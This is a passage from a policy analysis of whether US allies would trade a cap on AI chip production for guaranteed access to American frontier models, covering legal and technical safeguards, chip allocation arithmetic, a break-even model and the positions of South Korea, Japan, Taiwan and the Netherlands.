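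Joint ownership would give allies a share of the income and perhaps a vote on prices, priorities and when to retire models, but the company would still have to obey an American order to cut them off. Belfield's partnership, for example, would keep its clusters in the United States, so the American government could forbid allies to use machines they partly owned. Allies would be better protected if they had some of the machines in their own countries, along with a copy of the model weights and engineers who could run the models.

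Aarne and Petrie discuss a more drastic form of mutual dependence, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing through the licensing system. They do not expect governments to use this veto regularly, but it could give a weaker state leverage to ask for shared technology. It would also make American companies depend on foreign approval for chips in their own data centres. Washington would be unlikely to accept that in return for an ally's restraint.

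### A right to resume chip production

A cap agreement could penalize the United States for withdrawing the promised access by giving a chip-producing partner the formal right to make more AI chips if that happened. Aarne and Petrie note that states able to make chips could leave a hardware-based agreement by producing chips without the controls, but only gradually, which would give others time to react.

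How soon the penalty took effect would depend on what had happened to the factories. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long an idle AI-chip line would take to restart, but other figures give a rough range. AI chips took only a small share of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so TSMC could keep most of its advanced plants busy with phone and laptop processors and later switch some capacity back. The first new chips would still take months, because an advanced wafer takes that long to make. The specialised memory and packaging lines might take longer to restart, especially if their engineers had left. If the owners had dismantled a plant, rebuilding it could take years.

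The ally would then have to install the chips and train a model, and even A.X K1's main training run took more than two months. A realistic delay is therefore between most of a year, if production lines had kept running, and several years, compared with 18 days for the June suspension.

The right to resume could therefore deter a long breach, but it would not help anyone during a short one. Using it over a small interruption would also be disproportionate, since extra production could cause the cap to collapse for everyone. An agreement could make the threat more believable by releasing a fixed number of additional chips for each month of lost access.

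The partner would still depend on American chip designs and technology, so it would need to have design licences, spare parts and software before the dispute began. Allies without chip factories would have no such right and would have to hope that a producing partner acted for them.

### Safeguards against three threats

These ratings are judgements about how each safeguard would probably work, since most have never faced a test.

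| Safeguard | Policy dispute | Emergency order | Provider's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive promise or licence exception | Some: breaking it has a political cost | Little: officials can override it | None |
| Statute with limited grounds and notice | Strong, until Congress changes it | Some: could narrow and shorten the order | None, unless it also binds companies |
| Treaty | Some: creates an obligation and a notice period | Little: a security exception would probably apply | Little |
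| Equal-treatment clause (Geist) | Some: bars exclusion by nationality | Little: allows a ban on everyone | None |
| Contract with damages | Little: a government order overrides it | Little | Strong |
| Chips on allied soil or in reserve | Strong for a few years | Strong, if nobody can lock them remotely | Strong, if the ally has a model to run |
| Weights held by a domestic operator | Strong for the version held | Strong for the version held | Strong for the version held |
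| Weights in escrow | Strong, if held outside American control | Some: release takes time | Strong, if the terms cover it |
| Portability | Some, if a non-American supplier has capacity | Some, on the same condition | Strong, while there are other suppliers |
| Hardware-enabled guarantee | Potentially strong, but unbuilt | Potentially strong, unless Washington holds the keys | Potentially strong for a model already delivered |
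| Supply-chain leverage | Some to strong, for the few that have it | Little: works too slowly | Little |
| Joint ownership | Little, if the machines are in America | Little | Some: partners may have a vote |
| Right to resume chip production | Some: deters a long breach | None in the short term | Little |

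## Under a cap, is access worth more to an ally than its own AI?

An ally with guaranteed access would depend on AI chips that American companies also want. Legal and technical safeguards can restrain a government that wants to cut an ally off, but they help less when there are too few chips for everyone. The same shortage would hold back a national programme, so a cap makes both options worse.

### American buyers are already short

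The chip shortage of 2026 reached even the largest American companies. Google reportedly could not meet its chip production targets for the year because it had not secured enough manufacturing capacity, according to CNAS. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what his company could make. TSMC has since run its busiest lines at or above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have already booked all the capacity of its fourth Arizona plant, which is not yet under construction.

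Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030.

A developer short of compute has to limit customers' use, raise prices, cut research or train smaller models. Under a cap, serving an ally would force American developers to do more of this for as long as the cap lasted.

CNAS calls the current allocation of chips zero-sum but still recommends exporting them aggressively to democratic partners, partly because American AI companies need data-centre capacity abroad. That reason would probably weaken under a cap. Foreign sites are most useful when American companies have chips but not enough electricity to run them. Electricity was the usual constraint in 2024 and 2025. Once chips are the tighter constraint, American sites could probably use most of them.

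Congress has considered giving American buyers priority by law. In 2025, senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip sellers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text that December. No such rule appears to have become law since. Under a cap, American buyers would have a reason to ask for priority over allies too.

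### A share or a fixed amount?

The wording of a guarantee would determine who bears a shortage. Suppose governments cap output at 6 million AI chips a year. American buyers want 7 million, and the United States has promised its allies 20 percent of that output, or 1.2 million. If American buyers get all the rest, they have 4.8 million, 2.2 million fewer than they want.

Without a promise, the allies might get nothing, because American buyers could take all 6 million and still want another million. If American buyers had first claim, output would have to reach 8.2 million for the allies to get their full 1.2 million.

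If governments tighten the cap to 3 million chips, a promise of 20 percent gives the allies 0.6 million, so they and the American buyers each lose half their supply. A promise of a fixed 1.2 million instead protects the allies' full supply but leaves only 1.8 million for everyone else, a fall of almost 63 percent.

| Promise to allies | Cap | Allies get | American buyers get | American shortfall |
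|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of output | 6 million | 1.2 million | 4.8 million | 2.2 million |
| 20 percent of output | 3 million | 0.6 million | 2.4 million | 4.6 million |
| 1.2 million chips | 3 million | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 5.2 million |
| Whatever American buyers leave | 3 million | None | 3 million | 4 million |

The fixed amount looks safer for the allies but would be harder for Washington to honour. The allies' share of world output would double to 40 percent just as American companies lost most of their supply. When uranium enrichment capacity ran short in 1974, officials put American utilities first. A percentage is easier to defend at home because the allies visibly take the same cut as everyone else. It would also give them more chips if governments loosened the cap.

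A compromise would be to promise 20 percent with a minimum of, say, 0.8 million chips. At a cap of 3 million, American buyers would get 2.2 million. The promise should also specify computing power and not just the number of chips, since a supplier could otherwise keep the newest chips at home and deliver the agreed number of older ones. It would need a price rule too, because an ally might be unable to afford its allotment.

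An ally that owns its chips would feel a cut gradually. If chips last five years and the allies have been receiving 1.2 million a year, they have 6 million in use. When deliveries fall to 0.6 million, they retire twice as many chips as they add, so the total falls to 5.4 million after one year and 3 million after five. An ally that rents computing time could lose half of it as soon as the new allocation took effect.

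### Leicht's case for buying from several suppliers

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that most countries should import frontier AI because they need it but cannot build it. He expects small differences in capability to matter in competitive markets, as they do for high-speed traders, who pay heavily to save microseconds. Governments may also need strong models to deal with AI-written legal filings and to defend against attackers who have stolen or copied strong models.

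Ordinary subscriptions would not be secure enough, in his view, because young AI companies keep changing their prices and products. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with several major developers. These would supply models to the government directly and set conditions for contracts with domestic businesses. Leicht distinguishes three risks, with a different remedy for each:

- A supplier may raise its prices or sell a weaker version. The customer needs software that lets it change models easily.
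- A supplier may divert computing power to its own training runs or to customers at home. The customer needs providers with data centres in different places, or enough computing power of its own.
- A supplier may cut the customer off completely. The customer needs secure domestic systems for national security, and a developer in a friendly country that it could fall back on, even if that developer's models are weaker.

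On the second risk, he notes that nobody can stockpile AI capability and that an exporter can always claim a shortage that no contract covers. A cap would make that claim easier to believe because it would often be true.

Diversification works best when suppliers run into trouble at different times. Under a cap, a data centre in Norway and another in the Gulf would both need chips from the same limited output. An ally with contracts at both would still be protected if one company changed its terms, but both could run short of capacity at once. A cap would therefore make having some computing power at home more valuable, but also harder to achieve.

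In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) disputes that frontier models are essential to creating value. She was responding to a later essay in which Leicht saw more promise in European industrial AI than he had before. She argues that tying Europe's industry to American AI developers would leave it more captive to them. If she is right about the value of frontier models, guaranteed access to them is worth much less to an ally.

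### His $500 billion alternative

The June shutdown led Leicht (2026) to set out in *The Moonshot* what a serious rival project would require. He thinks countries need a frontier developer of their own, whatever it costs, if the best models bring a decisive economic and military advantage and allies cannot rely on the United States to share them.

Leicht's estimate of $500 billion over four years is far more than the cost of one training run, which the United States Studies Centre says could exceed $1 billion by 2027. A developer also has to pay for experiments, further training after the main run, and the AI agents that do much of its coding. The figures below are Leicht's, and he warns that those for chips and data centres may be substantially wrong, though they are probably of the right order of magnitude.

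| Item | Cost over four years, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275 to 300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and repurposed computing power before the new data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486 to 511 |

The likely founders would be the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because each needs its security relationship with Washington. He expects the project's first model to arrive within months of the first data centres opening and to be a few months behind the frontier. With luck, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launching.

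American export controls could stop the project before then, since it would need American chips. Leicht hopes that Nvidia would lobby to keep selling to it, and that the members would threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment and materials if Washington intervened. The United States could also try to split the coalition by offering one member generous access. Leicht suggests that members irrevocably commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, to discourage them from leaving.

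The project would need about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, or 750,000 a year. In the invented example, the allies get 1.2 million chips a year, so they could supply the project and have 450,000 a year left for everything else. If the cap fell to 3 million and the allies had been promised a percentage of it, their whole allotment would be 600,000, which is too few for the project. Each 10 percent rise in the cost of chips and data centres would also add nearly $30 billion to the project's cost.

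But a cap would also slow the project's competitors. Leicht based his estimate on one major American developer's scheduled expansion. If a cap halved that expansion, the project might need only half as many chips to keep pace. The American companies would still have the chips they bought before the cap, so the project's disadvantage would be greatest at the start and shrink as those chips wore out.

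Leicht presents the essay as either a plan or a demonstration of why the plan would fail. He doesn't expect any government to spend this much on what it still sees as a speculative bet, so in practice he again favors managing dependence through access deals and American investment. His two arguments are more compatible than they first appear, because he would import AI under present conditions and build it only if American restrictions became much worse.

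The two papers are harder to reconcile on weaker national models. In *Import Imperatives*, he recommends keeping a "fast follower" as a fallback, meaning a company such as France's Mistral that copies the leaders' methods and stays some months behind them. In *The Moonshot*, he argues that this would not solve the main problem. If Washington hides the best models, followers can't see or copy them, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper.

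This reasoning overlooks interruptions that are serious but temporary. A model a few months behind the best American ones could keep a tax office or hospital working through a suspension like the one in June, even if it could never compete with them. Leicht concedes that such models are useful for work on sensitive data and for tasks that don't need the best performance.

### Pooling part of the work

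Allies could also share some costs without trying to match the largest American companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool large training runs, computing power and testing but keep control of their own applications. It would start with hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where governments may insist on an operator under the legal control of a friendly country.

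Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, according to Brookings. The most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. It hoped to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. Five American companies may together spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

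Existing capacity is also small. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single cluster that Amazon and Anthropic use at New Carlisle, Indiana (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie expects that even the gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

The *Blueprint for multinational AI development* is more optimistic about pooling, but it counts planned and "within-reach" computing power along with what exists. A cap would put those future additions in doubt, because European governments could finish the buildings and power connections on time and still have few chips to put in them.

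Industrial AI would be easier to continue under a cap. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings would use as a starting point, is expected to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. That is just over 2 percent of the allies' 1.2 million chips in the invented example, and would be under 5 percent if their allotment fell to 0.6 million. Such a project could survive a tight cap, but it would still need American permission to buy its chips.

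Brookings proposes that a member's rights to shared computing power and intellectual property depend on what it contributes. Major allocations would need a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate or block them. Binding purchase orders from governments would give the project early customers and give members a reason to stay. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so redirecting even a small part could support more development than current subsidies do.

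The European aircraft maker Airbus shows that joint projects of this kind can work. It had its own capital, customers with firm orders and clear responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a European attempt at shared cloud infrastructure, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. A pooled AI project would also need an agreed way to divide its chips, since the cap would prevent members from settling disputes by buying more.

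*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, puts guaranteed access first among middle powers' priorities. It describes home-grown models as more secure than dependence on the United States or China but probably too expensive for any one country, so it suggests sharing the costs and researching methods that might need less money than current frontier development. Chatham House points to smaller models and to distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one and reduces the computing power needed to train and run it. Under a cap, saving chips would matter more than saving money, but a distilled model still depends on somebody building the original.

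The blogger guywj, replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, argues that allies should use their combined position in the AI supply chain to bargain for access before deciding whether to risk everything on a frontier project. But if the bargaining failed, they could be worse off because they would have lost time to order scarce chips.

### Open models some months behind

An ally can download an open-weight model without paying for its training. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that such models were about four months behind the frontier, and Leicht describes them as "usually a generation behind". This delay hardly matters for many jobs, but it matters far more to a network defender when attackers have the newer model.

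Cheap open models also make a national programme harder to justify. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models are available at very little extra cost, which weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. An ally could adapt one of these open models to its own language and run it at home, but it would still need chips and would have to trust that nobody had hidden a harmful behaviour in the weights.

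A cap could lengthen or shorten the delay. Suppose American developers advance half as fast but open-weight developers can still copy them in four months. Open models would then trail by the amount of capability that two months of progress adds today. If the cap instead halves the speed of both groups, the capability gap stays the same as today, but open-weight developers take eight months to close it.

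The delay could also grow without limit. Open-weight developers may get few chips under a cap, or decide a scarce model is too valuable to give away. Leicht questions whether Chinese companies would keep publishing their best models once other countries depended on them. Existing copies would keep working, though, so an ally could plan around a model it had already tested.

### Speed and the size of the gap

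The choice between access and a national programme depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of open-source or other cheap ones. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium" and uses the two variables to define four scenarios: Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access, and Chokepoint World.

In Chokepoint World, AI advances quickly and a few companies are far ahead. Others cannot easily copy their systems, because performance depends on huge amounts of computing power and the companies have learned to prevent distillation. National security agencies want to limit who can use the best models, and allies lobby for special access. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think the June suspension already shows the beginnings of such a system.

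An access guarantee is most valuable to an ally when the best American model is far ahead of open models, but that is also when American officials have the strongest reason to refuse access. If the gap is small, the ally loses little by using an open model, and American officials gain little by denying it the best one.

A tight cap should slow progress, but its effect on the gap is uncertain. It could preserve the lead of companies that already have large data centres, or give followers time to catch up. Winter-Levy and his colleagues also point out that speed and the gap are connected, since progress that depends on a lot of computing power may favour whoever is already ahead. They advise governments to prepare for the most dangerous outcomes and keep their options open, and closing a national programme would remove one of those options.

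### A break-even test

A simple calculation, using invented values in billions of dollars a year, shows how the risk of a cut-off affects the choice. Access to American AI is worth 40 to an ally. A national programme is worth 25, because its models are weaker, and costs 10, so its net value is 15. A year with a serious cut-off costs the ally 100, more than access is worth in a normal year, because hospitals and companies have reorganised their work around American AI.

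If the yearly chance of such a cut-off is *p*, access is worth 40 − 100*p* on average. This is more than the national programme's 15 when *p* is below 25 percent.

The ally could also keep a fallback, such as an open-weight model and enough chips for essential services. Suppose this costs 4 a year and halves the loss from a cut-off. Access with a fallback is then worth 36 − 50*p*. The fallback is worth its cost when *p* is above 8 percent, because it then prevents an average loss of more than 4. Access with a fallback remains better than the national programme until *p* reaches 42 percent.

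| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Access alone | Access with a fallback | National programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 38 | 35 | 15 |
| 8 percent | 32 | 32 | 15 |
| 25 percent | 15 | 23.5 | 15 |
| 42 percent | −2 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 percent | −10 | 11 | 15 |

With these numbers, an ally that fears a cut-off every five or ten years should buy American access and keep a fallback. Building a full national programme makes sense only if the ally expects serious cut-offs almost every other year.

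The length of a suspension matters as much as its frequency. If an 18-day suspension like the one in June reduced the value of access by 5, access alone would still be worth 35 that year, more than twice the net value of the national programme. The ally would need to fear a much longer suspension to give up access.

A cap would change several of these numbers. If scarce chips doubled the cost of the national programme to 20, its net value would fall to 5, and access alone would be the better choice as long as the chance of a cut-off was below 35 percent. But rationing might also reduce the value of access, for example from 40 to 30. With both changes, the break-even point would return to 25 percent. A cap would probably also make a cut-off more likely.

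Nobody can estimate that chance well. June 2026 provides one case, but it involved neither a guarantee nor a cap. The United States Studies Centre quotes Dean Ball, who advised on Trump's AI strategy, as expecting an American licensing system for AI models with "no consistent rules". If he is right, past decisions will be a poor guide to future ones.

The calculation also treats the national programme as safe from American pressure, although Washington could stop the programme's supply of chips. Including this risk would lower the programme's value and make access look better.

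The test's other omissions favour keeping a national programme. It assumes the same chance of a cut-off whatever the ally does, but Washington has less to gain from threatening an ally that can manage without American access. A national programme may therefore make access safer and cheaper even if few people use its models. An ally without one would have to rely on other leverage, and Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before suppliers find alternatives.

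Average costs can also mislead. A 10 percent chance of losing 100 has the same average cost as a certain loss of 10, but a government may be unable to absorb a loss of 100 in one year. Cut-offs are also more likely during a crisis or a serious dispute, when the ally most needs its systems to work. A cautious government would therefore pay for a fallback even at some risks below 8 percent.

The test has no figure for lost skills either. If an ally closes its programme, its engineers will move to other employers and its universities will train fewer replacements. Restarting would cost much more than the 10 a year it had saved. As a rough guide to the cost, Leicht's budget includes $65 billion for staff, of which at least $10 billion would compensate recruits for the shares they gave up when they left American companies.

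## Would the chip-producing partners accept the exchange?

South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands are in a stronger position than other allies because an output cap could not work without them. An ally with no chip industry might have to accept a cap that others had agreed, but a chip-producing partner could refuse it. Unless Washington punished it, that partner would keep its chip sales, its own AI programme and ordinary commercial use of American models. The exchange therefore has to offer these partners more than they have now, and they can already buy much of the access it would guarantee.

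Washington is not known to have asked any of the four partners whether they would accept a cap in return for guaranteed access, though officials may have discussed it privately. The partners' spending and their officials' statements since June 2026 are the best guide to how they might answer.

### What a cap would do to chip sales

A cap would not necessarily reduce chipmakers' revenue. If factories had to make 20 percent fewer AI chips, a 25 percent price rise would keep revenue unchanged. A 50 percent rise would increase it by 20 percent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), while a 10 percent rise would reduce it by 12 percent. Some memory prices rose by far more than 25 percent in the recent shortage, so a moderate cap might raise chipmakers' revenue, much as a government-approved cartel would.

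But the industry would lose its growth. If output would otherwise have doubled at today's prices, a cap at the present level would halve future sales, and prices would have to double to make up for it. The access guarantee could keep prices down, since allies would want a rule on what they pay for chips and American buyers might demand the same.

A cap could enrich Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers by raising chip prices, but the companies that equip new factories would lose sales. A chipmaker barred from expanding needs fewer lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and fewer tools from Japan. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would still sell replacements, and machines for making phone and car chips.

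### South Korea

South Korea has two state projects to build AI models. The older one, the national AI foundation model project, began in 2025 as a contest between Korean developers. Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. In August 2026 an official put the cost of renting GPUs for each team at about 40 billion won (some $30 million) for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

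The contest has produced good models. Motif 3, from the startup Motif Technologies, ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that Motif 3 was the best model from outside the United States and China. The government still eliminated Motif because evaluators rated its model lower for practical use.

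Korea's sovereign model project originally aimed for about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials now admit the competition has changed, especially since Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos. They have kept the project, with two finalists due in February 2027, but want it to focus on models for industry and public services.

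A separate frontier project is due to start in March 2027. The South Korean government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) as a shareholder, and companies would have to match it. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won is expected to provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and 0.8 trillion is expected to go to training data. The project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models. An access guarantee would most obviously replace this part of South Korea's programme.

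The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The science ministry will spend 9.4 trillion won on AI, including 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and the training of specialists (The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026). The article does not list the frontier project separately. A public-private investment fund is to invest at least another 10 trillion won in AI-related businesses in 2027 (The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors*, 2026).

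South Korea briefly had some of the best access of any ally. On 3 June the science ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency could use Mythos through Project Glasswing. Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were reportedly included too, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. Nine days later the American order cut off the Korean participants along with everyone else. South Korea got no exemption, even though Samsung and SK Hynix make memory that American AI depends on. When ordinary access returned on 1 July, foreign partners' use of Mythos 5 was still under negotiation.

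Seoul responded by building more of its own AI. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a Korean cybersecurity model to be ready by the end of 2026. Developers would make it by training existing national models on security data. In *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, Park (2026) links the plan to the American restrictions. Bae later gave cyber threats as one reason for the frontier project.

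Nam's *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) quoted Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, who wrote that South Korea should keep cooperating with other countries while securing its own capabilities, since a similar cut-off could happen at any time. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, came close to proposing an exchange in the same article. He argued that no advanced model can run without semiconductors, so South Korea should use its strength in making them to become a trusted partner and keep its access. But Lim wants South Korea to earn access by supplying chips, while a cap would require it to supply fewer.

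South Korea could lose a very large amount of income and investment. Its exports reached $930 billion in the first ten months of 2026, lifted by demand for AI chips, according to The Business Times' *South Korea’s Lee vows to make bold AI investment*. Samsung and SK Hynix are leading an 800 trillion won ($600 billion) private programme to build chip factories in the south-west. If a cap made part of that programme pointless, the region would lose building work and later factory jobs.

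The South Korean government would lose money too. It expects its deficit to shrink from 3.9 percent of GDP in 2026 to 0.1 percent in 2027. President Lee Jae Myung has proposed a Future Response Fund of 162.3 trillion won, about 35 times the planned state investment in frontier AI, to be paid for largely by extra tax revenue from the chip boom. Giving up the frontier project would save South Korea very little compared with what a tight cap could cost it.

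### Japan

Japan's main project is more specialised. A SoftBank consortium leads the project, and its new company, Noetra, is building a domestic model for "physical AI", which controls robots and machinery. The government has committed up to ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) over five years, with ¥387.3 billion in the first year and later payments tied to progress, according to Chen (2026) in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*.

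Noetra and a national research institute intend to release a first model by March 2027 and improve it every year with data from manufacturers. The economy ministry wants to make it widely available to Japanese companies and narrow the American and Chinese lead in this field, according to Jiji Press's *Япония выделит 387,3 млрд йен на создание отечественной модели ИИ* (2026).

Large Japanese companies already rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba. Japan was also among the countries reported to be joining Project Glasswing in June. But companies increasingly worry about sending sensitive information, such as a factory's operating condition, abroad. SoftBank's partners, which include Honda, Sony, Nippon Steel and three large banks, plan to process all the data in Japan, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*.

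An American model hosted overseas would not meet that requirement, but a copy of the weights might, if Japanese engineers could run it in Japan and adapt it to factory data. Japan would then buy the general model and do the specialised work itself.

Ren Ito, chairman of the Japanese company Sakana AI, makes a stronger case for access. In *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, Ito (2026) argues that a national champion is usually the wrong response to the June suspension, because technical leads vanish within months and even tens of billions of dollars may not be enough to catch up. Ito recommends that close American allies first try to preserve their access, and also learn to test models themselves and switch between suppliers so that losing one supplier does less harm.

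Ito, who speaks for industry and not the Japanese government, would probably dislike the exchange because he wants access that does not depend on political alignment or require a country to surrender its digital sovereignty. He also thinks that being able to switch suppliers makes coercion less effective, but switching would help less under a tight cap, when most suppliers with spare capacity would be American.

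The losses to Japan's chip industry would depend on which companies a cap affected. Sales of ultra-pure materials depend on how many wafers factories process. Since AI chips have taken only a small share of leading-edge wafers, materials firms could sell much of their output for use in other chips. Toolmakers are more exposed because they depend on chipmakers building new production lines. Guaranteed access would do little for a toolmaker that lost its orders, even if it helped carmakers and banks.

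### Taiwan

Taiwan's state AI programme is small for a country that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its national science council is developing a language model called TAIDE and building public computing capacity. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan unveils four semiconductor pillars for Smart Nation 2.0 plan* that the planned technology budget for 2027 is NT$182.3 billion ($5.7 billion), up about 9.5 percent, and that the biggest increase goes to computing power and infrastructure for sovereign AI.

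Taiwan's fastest public machine, Nano 4, has 1,760 of Nvidia's H200 chips and 144 of its newer Blackwell chips. Shan (2026), in *Nano 4 supercomputer to launch in third quarter*, quotes the director of the national computing centre as saying that a limited budget had left Taiwan slightly behind. A third of the machine is for the government, so that it does not have to use other countries' models. The centre expects Nano 4 to help train models for finance, law and defence.

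Private companies are supposed to provide most of the rest. Under a government scheme, they would build, own and operate computing centres with more than 10,000 GPUs within a year, according to Focus Taiwan's *MODA project aims to boost private investment in computing power* (2026). Subsidiaries of the electronics makers Foxconn and Gigabyte have passed the first review and could sign contracts by the end of 2026.

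Another manufacturer, Wistron, promised 2.4 million hours of AI computing in 2026 and three years of support for an open-source Taiwanese language model (Lee's *Wistron backs Taiwan's sovereign AI effort with 2.4 million computing hours*, 2026). If each hour means one chip running for an hour, the total is equivalent to about 274 chips running all year.

Taiwan's digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, says he wants sovereign AI because a model is subject to the law of the country where its servers are and usually carries the viewpoint and ideology of the country that trained it. 聯合新聞網's *AI自主抗衡大國／我衝算力 打造有「台灣觀點」的AI* reports his complaint that foreign models can answer in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, while repeating other countries' political narratives. Because China denies Taiwan's statehood, this is a security concern for the Taiwanese government as well as a cultural one.

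Taiwanese users can buy ordinary American models, but it is less clear whether Taiwan is included in the restricted programmes. Press reports in June named several Glasswing countries, including Japan and South Korea, and did not mention Taiwan, though the lists were incomplete. Taiwan also has no defence treaty with the United States and has not signed the main Pax Silica declarations. An American promise to Taiwan on AI would therefore have weaker alliance ties behind it than the same promise to Japan or South Korea.

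Yet Taiwan may find it hardest to refuse Washington, because it relies on American military support. It also has an unusual reason to worry about a cap, since many people there believe that the world's need for Taiwanese chips gives other countries an incentive to defend the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield". A cap that stopped new plants elsewhere might preserve this advantage by keeping production concentrated in Taiwan, but one that reduced demand for Taiwanese chips could weaken it, and access to AI models would not make up for a greater risk of war.

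Inspection would also be difficult for Taiwan. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it might be unable to join a treaty on equal terms. If China belonged to the agreement, Taiwan's government would have to decide whether to let an agency with Chinese members count the chips leaving TSMC's plants.

### The Netherlands and the European Union

GPT-NL, the Dutch national model, would be the easiest of these programmes to reconcile with an access guarantee, because it does not try to reach the frontier. It has a public budget of €13.5 million. The research organisation TNO leads the project, in partnership with the national forensic institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. TNO says in *GPT‑NL* that the model will strengthen Dutch and European digital autonomy.

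Five pilots of GPT-NL began in early 2026, and the interior ministry is paying for three of them. One tests whether the model can improve an assistant that answers residents' questions for nearly 30 municipalities, and another uses it to draft official letters in plain language. Engineers at the forensic institute are adapting the model to sort large amounts of evidence. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that GPT-NL summarises text better than GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

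TNO's staff follow a "Copilot, unless" rule, using commercial AI tools by default and turning to GPT-NL when the data are too sensitive. Saskia Lensink, who works on the model at TNO, said in April that a sovereign model nobody used would be irrelevant. According to IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026), the developers aim for a "good enough" standard and justify the model on grounds of privacy, copyright and control of data. The Netherlands could keep this project and accept American frontier models without contradicting its current policy.

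The EU's planned AI gigafactories, large data centres for which the European Commission invited bids in July, would need far more chips than GPT-NL. If the EU's final rules on foreign cloud and AI services require a European-controlled operator for some public work, an American-run service would not qualify for that work, even if Washington had guaranteed the supply.

In July, while still seeking access to Mythos, the Commission refused to negotiate its "sovereign legislation". That rules out trading changes to EU law for access, but leaves open whether Europe would accept a limit on chip production. Axios expected the planned dialogue between the EU and the United States to cover both frontier models and chip supply chains, so the two sides may have a forum for discussing an exchange.

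The Dutch government decides on export licences for ASML's machines, while the EU writes its own AI rules, so a bargain covering both would need both to agree. Lost equipment orders would mainly hurt ASML, its suppliers and the region around Eindhoven, but people in all 27 member states could benefit from better access to AI. The Dutch government would therefore have good reason to ask the rest of the EU for compensation before it agreed.

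| Partner | Main national AI effort | What American access could not easily replace | Where a cap would hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Frontier project and a contest for national models | Cyber defence under national control | Memory makers, tax revenue, planned chip construction |
| Japan | Physical AI for factories and robots | Processing industrial data at home | Makers of chipmaking tools |
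| Taiwan | TAIDE and computing centres | A Taiwanese viewpoint, defence models | TSMC's growth, and possibly deterrence |
| Netherlands and EU | GPT-NL, AI gigafactories | European law and control of public data | ASML and its suppliers |

### Those who lose and those who gain

If a cap did reduce the industry's income, most of the loss would fall on chip companies, their workers and the towns where the companies had planned to build. These groups would be few, well organised and certain of their loss. The gains from access would be spread across many hospitals, banks, software firms and government offices. Most of them could already use American models, so they might not see a promise of secure access as a gain until the next cut-off.

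Some companies have a stake in both hardware exports and national AI. SK Hynix makes memory, while its sister company SK Telecom develops AI models and was in the Glasswing programme. Taiwan's Foxconn, Gigabyte and Wistron sell AI hardware and also support computing at home. These companies might lose sales abroad under a cap and their part in the national programme under the exchange, so they have two reasons to oppose it.

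An example with invented figures illustrates how large a transfer might be. Suppose a tight cap costs chip firms and their workers 30 trillion won a year after tax, and costs the government another 10 trillion in lost revenue. Suppose also that guaranteed access is worth 25 trillion more to the country's AI users than the access they would have had anyway. Even if the government collected all of the users' gain, it would be 15 trillion won short of covering the losses, so no transfer within the country could make everyone at least as well off as before. The United States or other members would have to pay the difference.

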